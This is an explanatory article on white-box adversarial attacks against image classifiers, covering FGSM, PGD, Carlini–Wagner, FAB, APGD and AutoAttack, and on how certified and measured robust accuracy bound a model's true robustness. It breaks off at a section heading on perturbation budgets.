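# White-box adversarial attacks on deep models and the evaluation of certified defences

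## What is a white-box attack, and what does a defence claim?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Lecture notes from MIT give the example of a pig photograph that an image classifier labels as an airliner after someone adds noise too faint for the human eye to see. A white-box attack is a search for such a change by someone who knows the model's architecture, weights and defence, and can therefore calculate which changes do the most damage. Researchers have proposed many defences, and for most of them the evidence is that the attacks people tried failed. Certified defences, a smaller group, come with a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the model's output.

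NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and the gradient-based methods to two groups who found them independently in 2013. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They changed each file step by step in the direction that lowered the detector's maliciousness score, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a deep network produce a chosen wrong label, and coined the term "adversarial example". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts that their altered photographs were sometimes indistinguishable from the originals, and that the same altered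 image often fooled several classifiers with different architectures or training data.

### The model and its gradient

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, x. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so x has 3,072 entries. Programmers usually rescale these from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. The classifier turns x into one score per class. These scores are the logits, z(x), and the class with the largest logit is the predicted label, f(x). *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines logits as the inputs to the softmax, a function that converts them into probabilities. For example, logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5 become 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The loss, L, measures how badly the output fits the correct label, y, and is usually the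 negative logarithm of the probability for y. In the example, the loss is 0.23 if the first class is correct and 1.73 if the second is.

Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the weights θ, using the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient has one entry for each of the 3,072 pixel values, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient in a single pass. Attackers use the loss or the logits rather than the predicted label because a tiny change to the image almost never changes the label, so the label doesn't show which direction to move in.

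A model can be split into an encoder, φ, which turns the image into a list of internal numbers called features, and a head, h, which turns the features into an output, so that z(x) = h(φ(x)). Szegedy and colleagues already trained classifiers on top of features in this way. In an ordinary classifier, the head may be a single layer. In a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, one image encoder can serve several purposes. A program may compare its features with those of a caption, or pass them to a language model that answers questions about the picture. An attacker who can push the features far enough from their original values may therefore disrupt every use of the encoder at once, without aiming for a particular wrong label, so some defences try to keep the features stable.

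### The search and its limits

Write δ for the change, so that the altered image is x + δ. Researchers state the search in two ways. One asks for the smallest change that works, in the form that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The other fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, and asks for the most damage within it. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, write this as:

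maximise L(z(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An attack that minimises the change to an image yields a distance for each image. An attack with a fixed budget for the change either succeeds or fails on each image, and most published robustness figures are counts of the failed attacks. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the right one.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image of four values, changing each value by 0.03 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.06. Changing only one value, by 0.06, makes both norms 0.06. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 therefore permits only the first change, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.06 permits both.

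The two measures differ much more on real images. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which gives a maximum ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, lets one value change by up to 36 steps, or all of them by about two thirds of a step each. Both budgets appear in the literature, and 36/255, though the larger number, is a much tighter limit on a change spread over the whole image.

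The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, which states the limits on the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since a large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Critics of a defence must also keep to its stated limits. If a designer claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5, an adversarial example with a change of length 2 may be interesting but does not break the defence.

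Limiting a change to a small norm is a crude way to ensure that it leaves the content of the picture alone. A slight rotation, for example, alters nearly every pixel value without changing what viewers think the picture shows. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats badly, but defend them on the grounds that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones, even though robustness to the former does not imply robustness to the latter.

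### Why evaluators assume full knowledge

In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot look inside the model but may still send it images and read the scores or labels it returns. NIST notes that recent methods often need fewer than a thousand queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and try the resulting images on the real target. Biggio and colleagues simulated this in their earliest experiments, with an attacker who knew the type of classifier but had to train a copy on separately collected data. Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks, because the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, for example its architecture but not its weights.

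The case for testing with white-box attacks comes from cryptography. Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works, because designs leak and are hard to replace. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to models and allow a defender only secrets that are easy to renew and that an attacker cannot extract by querying. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input qualify, but a fixed secret vector added to the output does not, since an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven published defences, sets a slightly lower minimum, under which a credible threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query. Robustness against an attacker with full knowledge carries over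 to attackers with less, but the reverse does not hold. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* warns that a defence that holds up only in black-box tests may rely on obscurity.

White-box attacks are also useful for measuring a system's worst case, even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas a directed search may find one quickly. White-box attacks are, however, a poor guide to what criminals do. NIST cites a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

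### Adversarial training

The main defence that offers no proof is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the trainer runs an attack on the current model, keeps the correct labels on the altered images, and updates the weights to lower the loss on them. Jung and Szyller define the aim as choosing the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss that any change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε can cause. Szegedy and colleagues tried training on adversarial examples in 2013, but each example then needed its own slow optimisation, and the method became practical only with faster attacks. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* notes that the method still makes training more complicated and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training gives no guarantee because nobody can compute the largest possible loss exactly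 for a large network. The trainer instead uses the worst change that one attack found, so the finished model may have weaknesses that this attack missed.

### Two claims and the gap between them

A defence can claim that particular attacks failed or that no change within the budget can succeed, and different evidence refutes each claim. As Jung and Szyller point out, one new adversarial example does not refute a report of 70% accuracy under attack, which already allows for failures on the other 30%. A certificate concerns one particular input, and a single counterexample within its radius refutes it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe uncertified defences as responses to particular attacks, each of which lasts until somebody finds a way around it. A certificate covers all the permitted changes, however an attacker might find them, but only the permitted changes.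 It also does not establish that the original prediction was right, since a classifier that gave every image the same label would be certified on every input. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that are both certified and correctly classified.

The quantity that everyone would like to know is the true robust accuracy: the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and would go on classifying correctly under every change within the budget. In general nobody can compute it for a network of useful size, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, so researchers close in on it from both sides:

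certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

Measured robust accuracy is the share of images a model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. Each successful attack is a counterexample, so the measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The true figure may well be lower, because the attack can miss adversarial examples.

The lower bound comes from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that an image is robust. As Maleki and Adibi (2026) explain in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, the verifier computes, for each wrong class, an upper bound on how far that class's logit could exceed the correct class's logit under any permitted change. If the bound is negative for every wrong class, the correct class always wins. If a bound is positive, the image may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose, and the result does not show which.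 A sound verifier can therefore fail to certify a robust image, but it never certifies a vulnerable one. (Certificates that rely on random sampling have a small stated probability of error.) Maleki and Adibi use "empirical robust accuracy" for the certified share, while most of the literature uses it for accuracy under attack.

Consider 100 test images, one model and one budget, with the following results:

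| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong label before any change | 20 |
| Correct at first, but the attack succeeds | 10 |
| The attack fails and the verifier finds no proof | 10 |
| The verifier proves that no permitted change succeeds | 60 |

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 unaltered images correctly. An attack leaves 70 of them correct, and a verifier certifies 60. Measured robust accuracy is then 70%, certified accuracy is 60%, and true robust accuracy is from 60% to 70%, depending on the ten undecided images. If a stronger attack breaks four of the ten, the upper bound falls to 66%. If a better verifier proves three more, the lower bound rises to 63%. In both cases the bound changes but the model does not. If an attack succeeds on one of the 60 certified images, there is an error in the proof or its software, or the attack exceeded the budget.

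In practice the gap ranges from almost nothing to about 50 percentage points. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) built a network that limits how much its output can change for a given change in input, and tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The network classified 81.1% of unaltered images correctly.

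| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |

The gap more than triples as the budget does. We cannot tell from these figures alone how much of the gap comes from loose proofs and how much from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. Lai and colleagues also list results from earlier work on networks trained specifically to make certificates easy to compute. One of these networks has a certified accuracy of 35.3% and an accuracy under attack of 35.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so its robustness at that budget is known almost exactly. However, it classifies only 48.9% of unaltered images correctly.

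The choice of verifier can matter as much as the network. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Maleki and Adibi put the upper bound at 48%. The slower of two verifiers, used alone, certified 22% of the images in 156 minutes, partly because it often failed to finish its calculation. When they ran the faster verifier first and the slower one only on the remaining images, they certified 36% in 72 minutes.

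*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) gives an extreme example, a text classifier whose input an attacker may alter by swapping words for synonyms. The attacks reduce its accuracy from 85% or more to about 50%, and its certificates cover no documents. Its robust accuracy could therefore be anything between zero and about 50%.

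## How do the standard white-box attacks work?

Most white-box attacks repeatedly compute the gradient of some score with respect to the image, then move the image a small step in the direction the gradient gives. They differ in the score they use, the size of the step and what they do when the image leaves the permitted region. Researchers designed many of the later attacks to fix a specific flaw that made an earlier one miss adversarial examples.

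### The linear case

A linear classifier needs no search, because a formula gives the worst change. Take an input of three values and a classifier that computes the margin

m(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + b

and gives the correct label when m(x) is positive. Suppose the margin at some input is 0.3. A change δ alters it by 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃, so the attacker has to make this sum lower than −0.3.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, each value can change by up to 0.1 independently of the others. The best attack changes every value by the full 0.1 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, so δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The margin falls by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, to −0.05, and the label flips. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the ℓ2 norm of the three changes together can be at most 0.1. The best attack makes each change proportional to its weight and opposite in sign, which gives δ ≈ (−0.087, +0.044, −0.022).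 The margin falls by about 0.23, to 0.07, and the label stays the same.

The largest possible drop under an ℓ∞ budget is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (here 3.5), and under an ℓ2 budget it is ε times their Euclidean length (here about 2.29). Dividing the margin by that sum or length gives the distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. The distance here is 0.3/3.5 ≈ 0.086 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.3/2.29 ≈ 0.131 in the ℓ2 norm.

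*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses this arithmetic to explain why images are vulnerable. With n input values and weights of average size w̄, an ℓ∞ change of ε can shift the output by εw̄n, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255 allow a shift of about 0.96. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

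### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but its loss is often nearly linear over short distances. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, treats the loss as if it were exactly linear and takes the best ℓ∞ step for that case:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so nearly every pixel value moves by the full budget. The attack requires computing only one gradient. The method is exact for a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. A budget of 0.25 raised that classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the same budget made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

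FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image. If the loss curves between that image and the edge of the perturbation budget, the step may end at an image the network still classifies correctly. When FGSM's inventors trained their network on FGSM examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, report that networks trained on single-step attacks remained overwhelmingly vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

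### Projected gradient descent

An obvious remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for both testing and adversarial training. Its update is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) ),

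where α is the step size and P is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest permitted point. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection just means clipping. If a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, the value must stay between 92 and 108, so a step that takes it to 109 ends at 108. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection shortens the whole change to length ε if it has grown longer, and the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size ε from the original image.

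PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget, and evaluators often run it several times from different points, because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima. At a local maximum, every small move lowers the loss, so the attack stops there even if another maximum is higher.

To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images and recorded the loss at which it levelled off. The end points lay far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions, yet their losses were almost the same, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. The experiment also compared PGD only with itself. Every run climbed the same loss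 by the same rule, so a fault in either would have affected them all.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A year before Mądry and colleagues' paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had approached the problem from the other side, by looking for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. The condition "the label is t" gives no gradient to follow. They therefore replaced it with a margin term f, which is zero or negative when t has the largest logit, and minimised the size of the change plus a multiple of that term:

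minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The constant κ sets the margin by which the wrong label's score must exceed the others, and Carlini and Wagner normally set it to zero. The constant c sets the balance between changing the label and keeping the change to the image small. If c is too small, the image hardly changes and keeps its label, while too large a value makes the attack succeed with a larger change than it needs. Carlini and Wagner searched for the best c for each image in 20 rounds, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each round.

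They also had to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so they instead wrote the altered image as x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimised over w, which can take any value while the image stays valid. Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding can undo a very small change. When it did, they searched further, altering one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again.

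Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven possible margin terms had the most lasting influence. On MNIST, with target labels chosen at random, the term based on logits succeeded on every image with an average ℓ2 change of 3.47. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, also succeeded every time but needed an average change of 4.35. A margin between probabilities succeeded on only 44% of images. They attribute the difference to how the target's logit and probability change along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one. The logit rises almost evenly, but the probability barely changes at first and then rises sharply. In their measurements, the gradient of the cross-entropy term was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one, so no single value of c suited the whole line.

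The attack found ℓ2 changes two to ten times smaller than the best earlier methods did, but usually took ten to a hundred times longer.

### The fast adaptive boundary attack

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) also looks for the smallest change, but does without a constant to tune. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, replace the network near the current image with its linear approximation and then use the distance formula from the linear case. For each wrong class l, the estimated distance to the boundary between l and the correct class y is

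dₗ = |zₗ − z_y| / ‖∇zₗ − ∇z_y‖,

where the norm in the denominator is the sum of absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack and the Euclidean length for an ℓ2 attack. The attack picks the class with the smallest distance and computes the nearest valid image on that approximate boundary. On the three-value classifier above, this single calculation would give the exact answer, 0.086 or 0.131. On a deep network the approximation is only locally correct, so the attack moves there, makes a new approximation and repeats.

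An older method, DeepFool, worked in much the same way, but it found boundary points farther from the original image than necessary because nothing in it favoured nearby ones. FAB computes two points on the approximate boundary, one nearest to the current image and one nearest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of them, overshooting slightly to help it cross the boundary. Whenever the new image is misclassified, FAB shrinks the change from the original by 10% and continues from there. It follows the boundary towards the original image this way and keeps the closest adversarial example it has found. FAB ends with a short search between that example and the original.

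FAB has no step size, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect its result. It returns a distance for each image, so one run gives the measured robust accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each. However, the original version needs the gradients of all the logits at every step, which is impractical for ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A targeted version avoids this problem by considering one wrong class at a time.

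### PGD with automatic step sizes

PGD remained the most popular attack because it took little compute and usually worked. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They addressed the step size with a new version, Auto-PGD (APGD).

*Stop Walking in Circles!* shows how a fixed step size can trap PGD in a cycle. If the loss keeps rising beyond the edge of the permitted region, each step carries the image over the edge and the projection brings it back, until the image alternates between two points on the boundary. Each step of plain PGD depends only on the current point, so once it revisits a point, it keeps repeating the same path. Very small steps avoid overshooting but did not reach a higher final loss in Croce and Hein's experiments.

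APGD starts with large steps, to explore the region, and shortens them as progress slows. At iteration k, with step size η, it first computes an ordinary PGD step,

u = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) ),

and then adds momentum, a share of the previous movement:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 · (u − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 · (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) ).

The initial step size η is 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Momentum keeps these long early steps from swinging back and forth too sharply.

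The algorithm reviews the step size only at certain checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints therefore fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
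2. The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

The first condition detects steps that are too long to climb steadily. The second catches cycles in which the loss rises on most steps and drops back on the others, without the run exceeding its previous best. After halving the step, APGD also returns to the image with the highest loss so far, because a shorter step searches a smaller neighbourhood, which should be around the best image found. With a budget of 8/255, the step starts at 16/255. If the algorithm halves it at all eight checkpoints, the final step is one sixteenth of a brightness level.

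The user sets only the number of iterations, and the schedule scales with it. When Croce and Hein allowed more iterations, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

### Choosing what to maximise

The other fault that Croce and Hein found in PGD lies in the cross-entropy loss. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i, the gradient of this loss with respect to the image is

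∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ∇zᵢ.

If the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so every term is nearly zero. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 keeps the ranking of the classes the same for every image, so exactly the same adversarial examples exist. But in the earlier example, with logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, the second probability falls to about 10⁻⁶⁵, which the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use round to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD does not move.

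Carlini and Wagner had seen this happen in defensive distillation, a defence in which the designer divides the logits by a constant such as 100 during training and removes the division afterwards. The network learns much larger logits to compensate. In their test, the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the logits, succeeded on every image.

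A margin between logits is therefore safer than cross-entropy, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits: in the example it goes from 1.5 to 150. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss,

DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −1.5/3.5 ≈ −0.43, and after multiplication by 100 it is −150/350, the same number. Adding a constant to all the logits does not change it either. The loss becomes positive only when a wrong class wins. The third-largest logit appears in the denominator because, with the second-largest in its place, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and would again give no direction. For attacks on a chosen class t, the numerator becomes z_y − zₜ, and the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits replaces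 z₍₃₎, which avoids the same problem when t ranks third.

Croce and Hein compared combinations of losses and step-size schemes on 43 defended networks, so the effects of the two can be separated. The table gives the average robust accuracy measured under each combination, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The PGD row uses momentum and the fixed step size that most often worked best.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
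|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.8% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| APGD | 54.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |

The automatic steps lowered accuracy by one or two points, and replacing cross-entropy lowered it by four or five. The logit margin and DLR performed about the same on average, but on individual networks the logit margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

Cross-entropy can also be a poor attack objective even when its gradient is usable. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two altered versions of one image. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30% and the strongest wrong class 20%, so the attack has failed, with a loss of 1.20. In the second, the correct class has 35% and one wrong class 57%, so the attack has succeeded, but the loss is only 1.06. Maximising cross-entropy would therefore select the first version, because it lowers the probability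 of the correct class without ensuring that any single wrong class overtakes it. A margin loss instead measures the gap between the correct class and the strongest wrong class, which determines whether the attack succeeds.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein combined them because different attacks fail on different models, and because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. The four parts are:

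- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 iterations. It is fast, uses the loss most common in the literature, and worked best against defences that contain randomness.
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. It covers models whose confidence ruins cross-entropy gradients.
- Targeted FAB, again with nine classes and 100 iterations each. It depends on neither a loss nor a step size, so it can succeed where a bad choice of either holds APGD back.
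- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients at all.

Targeting specific classes makes the attack much stronger on some networks. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, untargeted APGD on the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 48.4%, and the targeted version reduced it to 35.9%. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of those on ImageNet.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduces a black-box method that uses only the model's scores. For an ℓ∞ budget, the method begins by adding vertical stripes, one pixel wide, in which each colour value is ε higher or lower than in the original. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, shifts all the values in the square to the upper or the lower end of their permitted range. It keeps the change only if this reduces the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong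 class. The squares shrink as the search continues. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches, are particularly sensitive to them.

Square Attack is useful even to an evaluator with full access to the model, because it uses random search instead of gradients. The other three parts of AutoAttack need useful gradients, and a defence can make its gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Masking doesn't affect random search, so Square Attack finds some of the examples that the other parts miss. Its success relative to the other parts is also a warning sign of masking. On a model with informative gradients, it should be the weakest of the four, as it is in the tests of an adversarially trained network in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and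 Attenuation* (2026).

The results for four of the networks that Croce and Hein tested show how the parts complement one another. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
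| CIFAR-10, defence with vanishing gradients | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defence on which FAB fails | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point, which fits the conjecture that PGD misses little. The conjecture does not hold in general, because an evaluation of the second network using only cross-entropy would have reported nearly twice its measured robustness. On the third network, FAB found no adversarial examples and Square Attack did better than every white-box method. Square Attack was also the strongest attack on the MNIST network, even though that network was trained with ordinary adversarial training.

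Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. Its fixed settings prevent defenders from using weak ones and make results from different papers comparable. However, they also mean that the attack isn't adapted to the defence being tested.

### Stronger and cheaper attacks

Sriramanan and colleagues published an alternative, the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA), in the same year as AutoAttack. It addresses a mistake that PGD can make at the start, when the steepest direction leads towards a class whose boundary lies outside the budget while another class is within reach. GAMA maximises

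max_{j≠y} p_j(x′) − p_y(x′) + λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖₂²,

where p(x) lists the model's probabilities for the original image and p(x′) those for the altered one. The last term rewards any movement away from the original output and gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already changed most. The attack gradually reduces λ to zero, so that only the margin counts at the end. The aim is to get the benefit of trying every target class without the cost of a separate run for each.

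Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, saved computation in two other ways. They found that the starting points from which attacks succeed follow a pattern specific to each model, so their attack records the successful starting points in its first round and generates similar ones afterwards. It also ranks the images by loss before each new round and stops working on those that seem hardest to fool. Abandoned images count as robust, so any resulting error overstates the defence's robustness. On nearly 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower under this attack than under earlier methods, with about a tenth of the iterations.

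More recent attacks have continued to revise the loss. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) introduced the Probability Margin Attack, which maximises a margin between probabilities and outperformed the best previous single attacks. This seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner, who found a probability margin to be one of the worst losses. The results probably differ because Carlini and Wagner attacked ordinary networks, which are so confident that their probabilities barely change near the original image, whereas the newer work evaluated adversarially trained networks. If so, the best loss depends on the model, which is a reason to evaluate with more than one.

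The attack in *SDM* works in stages. It first lowers the probability of the correct class. Later stages widen the gap between the most probable wrong class and the correct one, while lowering the probabilities of competing classes so that one wrong class can win. Liu, Hu and colleagues use stages because maximising the gap directly tends to end in a poor local maximum. They report higher success rates than earlier attacks, with less computation. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that single attacks can now do better than combinations of several.

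Others have made the old methods faster. *Stop Walking in Circles!* keeps PGD with a fixed step and ends the run as soon as the image returns to a point it has already visited, since no later step could then succeed. This gives exactly the same result as the full run, with up to 96% fewer iterations. The paper also disputes APGD's advantage, because in its tests fixed-step PGD often did as well as APGD or better, and on ImageNet it usually came within one percentage point of AutoAttack's result. That is compatible with Croce and Hein's averages, in which the automatic steps gained only a point or two. These results are poor evidence for relying on PGD alone, because the networks that need other attacks are the unusual ones, such as the second and third in the table of AutoAttack results.

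Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, challenge AutoAttack's procedure most directly. They object that it uses a fixed amount of computation and that its result does not indicate how much a better attack would find. Their alternative builds on *AttackBench* (2024), which compares attacks under an equal allowance of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that AttackBench scores each attack by how close it comes to the smallest successful changes known. Scionis and colleagues start from a large pool of attacks that, like FAB, minimise the change. They build a combination step by step, each time giving more passes to whichever attack improves the overall result most per pass. Some attacks in the final combinations receive only 100 or 200 passes, because more passes rarely improved their results.

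They then tested the combinations on 13 defences that they had not used to build them. For ℓ2 changes, a combination with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For ℓ∞ changes, the combinations did so on up to 10 of the 13. For changes measured by the sum of their absolute values, the count rose from 8 with 4,000 passes to all 13 with 12,000. The method can also estimate how far a combination with few passes falls short of the whole pool, but the estimate does not account for adversarial examples that every attack in the pool misses.

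AutoAttack nevertheless remains the usual choice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. Researchers with too little computing power for the full version sometimes run a reduced one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the iterations from 100 to 40, which raised the reported accuracies by about half a percentage point compared with the public ranking. Leaving out FAB can matter more on other models, since it was the strongest of AutoAttack's four parts on the network with vanishing gradients in Croce and Hein's tests. *Stop Walking in Circles!* recommends running a fast attack first and using the slower ones only on the images that the model still classifies correctly, which saves time without weakening the test.

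## How is the strength of an attack set?

The strength of an attack depends on its budget, which is set by the norm and the value of ε, and on how thoroughly it searches within that budget. The search depends on the number and size of the steps, the number of restarts, the loss, and which wrong classes the attack tries. A larger budget lowers a model's true robust accuracy, while a more thorough search only brings the measured accuracy closer to the true value.

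### The customary budgets

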